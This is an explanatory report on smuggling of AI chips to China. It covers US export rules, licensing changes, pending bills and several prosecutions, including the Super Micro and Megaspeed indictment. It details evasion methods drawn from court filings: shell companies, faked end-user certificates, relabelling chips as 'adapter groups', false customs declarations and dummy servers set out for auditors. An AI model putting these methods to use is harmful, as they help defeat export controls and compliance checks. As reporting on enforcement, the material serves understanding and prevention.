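# AI chip smuggling: how it works, how it is detected and punished, and whether chip exports should depend on partner governments' action against it

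## What the export rules forbid and how AI chips are sold

AI chip smuggling is the physical movement of advanced AI processors into a country, nearly always China, in breach of US export rules. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia sells most of the chips relevant here: the H100 and H200, from its Hopper generation, and the faster B200, from the next generation, Blackwell. The chips usually come in servers of eight, and a developer training a large model connects thousands of chips together.

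AI chips differ widely in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The conversion is rough. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate by another think tank, the Institute for Progress, that China can make between 60,000 and 160,000 "Blackwell-equivalents" a year, or between 227,400 and 606,400 "Hopper-equivalents". Those figures imply about 3.8 Hoppers to one Blackwell, but comparing only the raw calculating speed of a plain B200 with a Hopper's gives a ratio nearer 2.3. An H200 calculates no faster than an H100 and so counts as one unit, although its larger and faster memory makes it better for many jobs.

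US legislators and officials want to keep this computing power from China's armed forces and intelligence services, and many also want to hold back China's AI industry as a whole. The controls have some effect because China cannot yet make enough good chips itself. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China's ruling party, cites an official US estimate that Huawei could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The committee rates Huawei's leading chip as roughly equal to the older H100.

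The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most export controls. It decides with other departments who gets an export licence, a government permission for a particular export that can carry conditions. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties that sellers need a licence to supply with US goods.

US jurisdiction over a chip continues after its first sale. The regulations cover the chip's export from the United States, its "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and its transfer to a new holder inside a foreign country. They also cover chips that a factory in Taiwan makes with American technology. A Malaysian company that sells an Nvidia server to a buyer in Shenzhen therefore needs US permission, even if neither party has ever been in the United States.

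### The rules, from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of the links between chips. It reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless given a strong reason not to. The rule covered the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia responded with the H800 and A800, whose slower links kept them outside the rule.

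BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the test on links and adopted a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. The main limit is a TPP of 4,800. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. A second test, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area, so that designers cannot avoid the rule by splitting the same computing power among smaller chips. From 17 November 2023 BIS also required a licence for sales to any company, wherever it was, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or any other country in Country Group D:5, the list of places under a US arms embargo.

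Nvidia then built the H20 for China. With a TPP just under 2,400 and a lot of memory, it was weak for training models but fairly good for running them. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. In July it reversed course and said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales to China.

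The arrangement for the much stronger H200 followed in January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) sets out the terms. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that:

- the chip is already on sale in the United States, and total shipments to China and Macau stay within 50 per cent of what the exporter has shipped to US customers;
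- the exporter certifies that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- the Chinese recipient vets its own customers, including any who would use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States tests every shipment.

The laboratory test also lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff. Factories outside the United States make these chips, so the exporter must bring them into the country for testing, and the tariff applies when they enter. Chips that stay for American data centres or research are exempt. IAPS doubts that this indirect charge on exports would survive in court and estimates that it could raise at most about $6.75 billion.

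IAPS, drawing on work at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that the policy could initially release up to 900,000 H200-equivalents of computing power, with the ceiling rising at first by 150,000 a quarter. It called the initial amount about two years of Chinese production, though the production range it cites implies anything from eighteen months to nearly four years. IAPS's more serious objection is that BIS has almost no control over a chip once it is in China, and the threat to refuse future licences would do little to deter a buyer who has just received several hundred thousand chips.

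Licensed sales have been intermittent. The House Select Committee reported that Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that could exceed 400,000 chips. But Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by early December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The January rule allows case-by-case review only for direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If the owner of an H200 in a Singapore warehouse asks to send it on to China, the application still faces a presumption of denial, as Morgan Lewis points out. So does an application to ship an H200 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country.

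The latest change concerned those subsidiaries. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had incorporated the November 2023 requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a new worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the scheme, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did, so a sale to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia needs a licence just as a sale to its parent does. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), issued on 17 June, added that the requirement covers servers and other products containing the chips, which is how most of the chips are shipped.

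A bureau spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance merely clarified requirements in place since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes a loophole that the government had left open for a year, with no clear count of the chips that went through it. Both accounts can be true, because the requirement stayed on the books but an exporter who read the May 2025 announcement could have doubted that anybody would enforce it. BIS is letting legitimate data centre operators go on using and servicing the chips they have "until further notice", rather than trying to undo what had happened in the meantime. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, complained that BIS had offered no new means of enforcement, such as a duty on chip producers to check that orders do not end up with Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

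As of 9 December 2026, Blackwell-class chips for China face a presumption of denial, H200-class chips get case-by-case review, and Chinese-owned companies need a licence everywhere outside the United States. A locally owned company in Malaysia or Singapore does not need one for the same chips, because BIS is not enforcing the worldwide scheme. The law firm Miller Chevalier (2026) noted in mid-2026 that the bureau had not yet formally removed the scheme from the regulations. The difference in licensing gives smugglers a strong reason to disguise Chinese orders as Malaysian ones.

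### From chip designer to end user

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors and packages them with stacks of fast memory from three main suppliers. Nvidia then sells the finished parts mostly to server builders such as Dell, Super Micro and Foxconn, which install them in machines with ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling.

The largest cloud companies buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder, ordering enough equipment to fill whole halls at a time. Smaller customers go through distributors, who hold stock and extend credit, and through resellers, who put together an order for a particular client and may never unpack the equipment. The end user is the person or organisation that finally possesses and uses the chips. By the time a server reaches the end user, it may have had four or five owners, each in a different country.

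Each seller knows its own customer, but knows about the next buyer only what that customer chooses to report. Nvidia can record which builder took a given batch. The builder knows its distributor, and the distributor has a purchase order from a reseller naming an end user that the distributor, the builder and Nvidia have never met. After delivery, the chip designer hears about a machine mainly when someone asks for repairs or technical support, and an owner with something to hide can avoid asking. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require customers outside the United States who rent out AI computing to install software that can track processors for US government audits. This will cover companies that keep their servers running where they said they would, but it is less clear what it will do about a reseller who never switches the servers on.

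A seller can break the export rules even if it cannot trace its chips after the sale. Many of the prohibitions depend on "knowledge", which the regulations define to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller that ignores strong warning signs can be liable without proof that it knew the destination. Morgan Lewis warns exporters that a buyer's signed promise will not protect them when other facts suggest the promise is false.

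### Licensed sales and rented chips

Chinese companies can also get American computing power without smuggling. One way is to buy chips lawfully, either an H200 under licence or a weaker chip, such as Nvidia's L20, that falls below the main limits. According to Faisal, Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its most recent quarter. A licensed chip can still become unlawful if its owner breaks the licence conditions or passes it to a forbidden user. Most smuggling begins with diversion, which means moving a chip to a place, user or use other than the one for which it was lawfully sold or exported.

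The other way is to rent chips abroad. A Chinese developer can, for example, sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, send its data and programs over the internet, and get back a trained model, while the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS has long held that this kind of remote access is not in itself an export, so the developer needs no licence and has not smuggled anything. The House Select Committee cites reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, in a build-out worth more than $2.5 billion. It also cites reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres.

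The committee slightly overstates the case when it calls restrictions on such access "non-existent". The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes BIS guidance from May 2025 under which a foreign company may be added to the Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese parties if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the company has broken no export rule. The H200 licences also carry conditions on remote users. But ordinary commercial rental of chips that a non-Chinese company lawfully owns remains legal. The May 2026 guidance did not change that, because it concerns who receives the hardware. An estimate of smuggling based on the number of chips available to Chinese companies will therefore be far too high unless it excludes rented ones.

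### The AI Overwatch Act and the 2027 defence bill

Congress may soon change several of these rules. The National Defense Authorization Act is the yearly bill that sets US defence policy, and legislators like to attach other measures to it because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July the House approved its version for fiscal year 2027 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. It includes the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips.

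None of this was law on 9 December 2026. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by Bloomberg and the *South China Morning Post*, the bill was going to the House Rules Committee that day. Final votes in both chambers would follow, and then the president's signature.

The AI Overwatch Act has changed a good deal since Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced it on 30 April with five colleagues from both parties. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would have made BIS refuse every licence for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which includes Blackwell, to China, the other countries of concern, and companies based there. The ban had no end date. It also covered any data centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which would have stopped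 Nvidia from designing another product to fit just under the threshold. Existing licences for weaker controlled chips, including the H200, would have ended immediately. BIS could have issued new ones only after Commerce had sent Congress a national AI strategy, and it would have had to give two congressional committees 30 days' notice before issuing each licence.

By July the ban had become temporary. The Office of Senator Jim Banks, in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), described an 18-month extension of the existing prohibition on the most advanced chips. For less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not undermine US supply, break the rules on end users or give unauthorised parties remote access. The January 2026 rule already requires much of this from exporters, but the bill would make Commerce itself certify it, and a later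 administration could not drop the requirement simply by rewriting a regulation.

If Faisal's report is right, the version that congressional leaders settled on in early December keeps a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class sales and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, where the April bill required only notice. It also goes further on renting, with language backed by Senator Dave McCormick and aimed at Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. The effect of that language depends heavily on how it is drafted. A licence requirement for the cloud company would directly cover the ByteDance arrangement in Malaysia, but a certification by Commerce about new chip sales would not affect existing rentals.

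The Remote Access Security Act, a bill separate from the three chip measures in the defence package, would address renting more fully. It would give BIS authority to restrict cloud access in the same way as it controls exports. In June, FDD Action (2026), the think tank's lobbying arm, published a coalition letter urging Congress to pass the bill alongside the three measures.

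## How a smuggling operation runs, from order to delivery

A Chinese buyer who wants the chips themselves, rather than computing power rented abroad, needs a chain of people in other countries: a broker, a company that will order in its own name, and the shippers and warehouse workers who move and disguise the goods. Filings in two US criminal cases describe such chains in unusual detail.

US authorities announced the first, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a small technology company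 in New York, with conspiring to smuggle goods, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data centre company, with conspiring to break the export control law. The business magazine The Wire China reported that both pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors brought the second case in March 2026 against Stanley Yi Zheng, of Hong Kong, and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of which contained controlled chips. The three allegedly meant to send the servers to China through Thailand. The supplier never delivered the servers, so the case is mainly useful for understanding the early stages, which the defendants discussed at length in text messages.

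### Chinese buyers and their brokers

Hsu got his leads from Chinese companies that wanted chips, according to court documents reported in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. His first customer was an unnamed company in Shenzhen. Another was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, which The Wire China linked to Shengda, a Shenzhen firm that handles logistics for data centres. Someone had set up Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address, and one of its suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. A logistics company has little use for thousands of AI chips, so Fortune Global was probably buying for somebody else.

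The broker connects such a customer with someone who can order from an American supplier. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists who may already run a legitimate trading company and notice how profitable the chips are. The defendants in the March 2026 case roughly fit that description. English's company sold IT equipment, Kelly's advised start-ups, and Zheng's supposedly offered fitness electronics.

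In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message promising "millions of dollars in profits per order" to new partners, who could find customers or act as a "pass through" for buyers in China. The figure is plausible, although a recruiter has reason to exaggerate. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a purchase order from the same group for 232 servers at $61.8 million, on which a $2 million profit would have been a margin of only about 3 per cent.

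Brokers leave a record in their messages. Zheng texted Kelly to remove every reference to China from the draft, adding that nobody could use their conversation as evidence against them. In February 2026, according to CRN, border officers at Newark airport detained Kelly's phone, which contained the group's chats.

### The front company and the false end user

An American supplier will not knowingly ship to the customer in Shenzhen, so the network orders under another name. Hsu used Hao Global, a shell company in Houston. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that the front was a Tampa property firm, which had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors told the court that the scheme sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025 (Fortune, 2026).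 English allegedly ordered in the names of two companies in Thailand.

A shell company needs its customer's money to place a $50 million order, and those payments create a record that is hard to explain away. The Justice Department counted more than $50 million in wire transfers to Hsu and Hao Global that originated in China, much of it sent through intermediaries in Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million directly. Two days later, Hsu paid the same sum to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order.

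The supplier also asks who will use the chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that his first order was for an end user in the United States and his second was for an AI company in Thailand. The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme, and Lenovo said that Hsu had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. In the March 2026 case, English allegedly signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the 750 servers were not destined for China. Six months later he signed another certificate, naming a second Thai company as the end user of 500 more servers. When Kelly told him that they needed details of his company, customers and revenue, English replied, "I fake these weeks ago."

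These certificates are easy to produce, but English's order fell through despite his. The deal began to fail in January 2024, when he asked the supplier to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about a compliance review. The supplier, which CRN identifies as probably Super Micro, noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai purchaser was on the thread. The chip maker, probably Nvidia, then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. The supplier held the order and refunded a part-payment of more than $20 million.

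Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its due diligence worked. That is a fair claim about this order, but the conspirators had just introduced their Chinese partner to the people vetting them. Hsu avoided that mistake and got a $10.8 million order past Lenovo's checks.

### Purchase and shipment through a third country

That first order, in October 2024, was for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips. If every board was full, Hsu paid about $22,500 a chip. His whole agreement with Lenovo, for more than 7,000 chips at around $160 million, works out to nearly the same price per chip. Lenovo called the transaction a standard domestic sale, and it must have looked like one to the supplier.

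In November 2024 a logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Hsu sent part of the second order through Atlanta in February 2025. BIS agents detained that shipment. Investigators said its shipping information was incorrect and misclassified.

The $160 million in the government's announcement therefore overstates what reached China, because it covers everything Hsu agreed to buy. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's affidavit supporting the charge against Gong, puts Hao Global's purchases from Lenovo at $60 million or more, and agents intercepted some of those goods.

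Smugglers use a third country to give the paperwork a believable destination. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on three counts. He allegedly smuggled servers worth more than $300 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors say he routed them through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026). Neither destination required a licence at the time, so customs officers checking the documents would have seen nothing missing.

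That advantage is shrinking. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. A false Malaysian address would then no longer avoid a licence application. Smugglers could still name an end user in another country, or in the United States as Hsu did on his first order.

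Freight companies and warehouses earn ordinary fees for this work and keep records of it, though some may not know what they are carrying. The New Jersey warehouse that later handled Hsu's chips worked for a Chinese logistics company. The company's orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents, which such paperwork would normally describe.

### New labels and false customs descriptions

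After the loss in Atlanta, Hsu began sending chips to warehouses around New York, where O'Neill alleges Gong had organised a relabelling operation. Gong recruited workers through a 20-to-30-person group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". He called them engineers, and they were supposedly there to test and inspect the goods. He paid one of them in cash or by cheque. The workers covered or removed Nvidia's labels and barcodes and applied new ones with the name SANDKYAN, apparently an invented brand. When an undercover agent asked one worker why, he said it was for "export purposes".

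The work was quick. On 29 April 2025 a member of the chat reported finishing that day's job of 60 units. The units appear to have been baseboards, and 60 would have cost $10.8 million at the price Hsu paid on his first order.

A new label helps only if it agrees with the customs filing. US exporters must file an electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for anything that needs a licence. From March 2025 a New York shipping company filed declarations for "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards", the same words as on the false labels. Its filings stated that the goods needed no licence, left the field for the export classification blank, and gave the final destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. The company named as the seller had an address in Colorado that turned out to be a shared office where nobody had heard of it. One bill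 of lading, the carrier's record of a shipment, was less careful: it listed 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" with Fortune Global in Hong Kong as the recipient. (O'Neill's affidavit calls the firm only "Hong Kong Logistics Company"; later filings identified it.)

Fake labels can attract attention. In *Criminal Complaint*, the affidavit against Yuan, Fox (2025) alleges that a Shenzhen contact told one of Yuan's employees to replace the labels on a separate batch, but Yuan forbade fake labels because he thought they would look suspicious. The employee allegedly removed Nvidia's labels and left the boxes without any.

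Investigators received a tip about the New Jersey warehouse on 10 May 2025. Three days later they took away more than $30 million worth of chips and other equipment. The smugglers believed thieves had taken the goods, and on 20 May someone connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return them. Yuan allegedly helped organise six inspectors, who compared the relabelled boards with photographs of the originals while agents watched on surveillance cameras. The money then arrived in a government-controlled bank account. When three lorries came for the chips the next day, agents detained the goods openly. Yuan and others then prepared a false story about the customer to try to get the chips released, according to Fox.

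In all, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Hours after the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s, one of the two models Hsu had smuggled, to vetted Chinese customers. One defendant's lawyers argued that the administration's internal deliberations might help prove his innocence. In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material and indicated that he would dismiss the case if they did not, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that he withdrew the order on 15 June, the day the trial was due to begin. He also postponed the trial without setting a new date.

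### The grey market inside China

Once the chips are in China, sellers have much less to hide. US law forbids the unlicensed shipment, but Tom's Hardware reports that buying and using the chips was not illegal in China in the years after the controls began. Dealers can therefore sell them on a grey market, outside the manufacturer's authorised channels but without breaking local law. Public institutions also advertise for chips and computing power. Reuters found a tender from August 2025 in which a Chinese air force medical university asked for eight H200s, and another from Beihang University, which has a history of defence research, for rented computing power of the same class.

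For *Covert Compute*, published in September, C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, systematically reviewed Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. The chips were usually a small item in a much larger contract. In one example from C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, an institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". The supplier, a subsidiary of a state-linked technology group, was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

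The average is about $30,000 a chip. Subtracting Hsu's $23,000 from this would not give the smugglers' mark-up, because the university contracts include older and weaker models. The contracts also don't show when a chip entered China. An A100 could have arrived legally before October 2022 and sat in a dealer's stock. The records are good evidence that a market exists and that institutions with defence ties buy from it, but weaker evidence of recent smuggling.

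C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, almost exactly the price of one server in the purchase order that CRN describes. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, had earlier searched export data and found six smaller shipments to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total.

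C4ADS believes that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, which is very likely given its method. The analysts could count only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so they could find exporters who wrote "Nvidia H100" on a customs form but would have missed every box that left New York described as an adapter. At Hsu's prices, $13.4 million would buy fewer than 600 chips, whereas the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025.

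How much the grey market matters depends partly on what buyers can do with small lots of chips. Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was a "nonstarter", because data centres are complex systems and the company does not repair or support restricted chips. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, agreed that schemes like Hsu's were unlikely to supply the hundred thousand or more chips that a leading AI developer needs. But he said research institutes and military users often run simulations on much smaller clusters, for which a few hundred chips could be plenty. Nvidia disputes that the Chinese military depends on its products at all.

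### Small consignments, broker networks and cloud companies

The shipments that C4ADS found are too small to investigate one at a time. Spending months investigating a single server probably costs the government more than the seizure is worth, and Heim told The Wire China that reducing smuggling to zero would not be cost-effective. Small traders can still be detected because the same importer appears repeatedly in the customs records of Vietnam or Malaysia. Governments can search those records in bulk and then cut off the importer or the reseller that supplies it. Most of the data belong to the transit countries, so this approach depends on their customs services.

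Broker networks like Hsu's place orders worth tens of millions of dollars, large enough to justify individual checks. These orders depend on a false statement about the end user, which a supplier can test before shipping by contacting the supposed user independently and asking where the deposit came from. Informers also help investigators. A tip led agents to the New Jersey warehouse, and an anonymous email with screenshots alerted BIS to English's company in early 2024. Grunewald favours a bill that would reward people who report violations, possibly with a share of the penalty.

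Neither approach does much to stop a cloud company from diverting its own chips. Such a company can have a real data centre, real customers and a good reason to order thousands of servers, so it may pass every check before the sale. Trade statistics are little help either, because a data centre boom would produce the same figures as large-scale diversion. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion worth of AI processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. The biggest alleged schemes involve diversion hidden behind apparently legitimate demand. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Super Micro of helping to divert servers in a $2.5 billion scheme, and an indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026 alleges that an executive acting for Megaspeed, a large importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, conspired to send servers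 to China, as PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports. To catch this kind of diversion, someone has to check repeatedly after delivery that the chips are still in the building. These checks don't stop restricted buyers from renting chips through remote access, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls "a path of least resistance" for them.

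## A worked case: the Super Micro and Megaspeed indictment

In the largest chip smuggling scheme that US prosecutors have alleged so far, they accuse a co-founder of Super Micro, a Californian server builder, and a manager in its Taiwan office of sending servers to China through a customer in South-East Asia. Prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment on 19 March 2026. On 8 December they unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the first, adds a Chinese businessman as a defendant and ties the scheme to Megaspeed. One man has pleaded guilty, and no court has yet tested the allegations against the others.

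### The four men charged

| Name and age | Position | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71 | Co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro when charged | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53 | General manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office when charged | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44 | Outside broker and Super Micro contractor | Pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 |
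| Shuwei "Sam" Shao, 52 | Owner and chief executive of a Chinese electronics company | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

Liaw was released on bail after his arrest in March, according to CNN's Scannell. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Super Micro put him and Chang on leave and ended Sun's contract. No company is a defendant.

Prosecutors accuse Liaw, Chang and Shao of conspiring to break the export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Sun admitted the same three conspiracies and a fourth count concerning obstruction of justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea strengthens the government's account, because he could now testify about the fake servers that prosecutors say he handled himself, but it doesn't settle what Liaw knew.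 Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027.

### One order, from the sales office to China

The scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The fullest official description of how it worked is *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the announcement of the March charges by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers whose customers were in China, then directed executives of a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its own name. The announcement doesn't identify the company, but press reports have placed it in Bangkok.

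Super Micro next had to approve the allocation of servers to Company-1. To get approval, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records showing that Company-1 would use the machines itself. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. Up to this point, the paperwork described a sale by a well-known manufacturer to a company that had really placed the order, and a Taiwanese customs officer would have had little reason to question it.

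Company-1 later allegedly used a logistics company to repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. The conspirators agreed on quantities and Chinese delivery addresses over encrypted messaging apps. If prosecutors are right, a director of the supplier helped choose the false customer, whereas Hsu, the Texas businessman in Operation Gatekeeper, was an outsider who had to persuade his supplier that his customers were genuine.

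Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office's most specific allegation is that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers, about a fifth of that total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the goods diverted. Prosecutors evidently believe that much more than $510 million worth was diverted, since they describe Company-1 as a pass-through, but they gave no figure for the rest in their March announcement.

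The difference matters for estimates of the whole trade. The servers in the Zheng case cost about $266,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,900 servers, or about 15,000 chips, and $2.5 billion would buy about 75,000 chips. Both chip counts are probably too high, because *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment, lists the more expensive B200 among the chips involved.

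### Megaspeed and Shao's companies

The US government has been investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, since 2024. The December indictment accuses it of helping to divert Nvidia technology while presenting itself as a legitimate cloud provider, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed itself.

Shao allegedly financed purchases and coordinated the shipments. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that Shao used his companies as a front to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Shao's electronics company is affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military, according to the indictment as reported in The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked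 with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

The military connection is easy to overstate. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, and describes the chips as going to the Chinese military among others. Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, said more narrowly that some of Megaspeed's customers had "ties to the Chinese military". A large Chinese conglomerate with such ties could still want servers for its civilian business. The allegation is serious, but it doesn't establish that a military unit received the machines.

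Super Micro's compliance staff stopped business with Megaspeed in late February 2025. The most detailed account of what followed is *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) by Inquisitr, an outlet that produces its stories with AI tools. Prosecutors say Sun told Liaw that Super Micro's compliance checks had ruled out Megaspeed as a customer. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted him that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If prosecutors can authenticate that text, Liaw will find it hard to argue that he was deceived about the customer.

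On about 1 April 2025 Liaw sent Shao a message thanking him for "bringing big business", but did not say which business he meant. The $510 million in sales to Company-1 began a few weeks later. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list in June. In July, according to the indictment, Liaw told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for a new allocation of servers and asked whether he could "quickly order 256".

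Megaspeed's total imports were much larger than any of these orders. Press reports have put them at about 136,000 Nvidia processors, while about 86,000 were catalogued at its sites. The other 50,000 or so could have gone to China, but they could also have been in transit, in storage or at a site that the catalogue left out, and some could have gone lawfully to another owner. A gap of that size is a good reason to demand serial numbers and addresses for every remaining chip, but it doesn't by itself show that Megaspeed diverted any of them.

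### The replica servers

As Company-1 bought more, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on its shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and managed access to the sites with Company-1's executives, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. He also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases. Liaw pressed the compliance staff to "speed up their compliance review", Gulf News reports.

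To give auditors something to inspect, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of Super Micro's machines, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors saw some of the dummies at a rented warehouse in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China.

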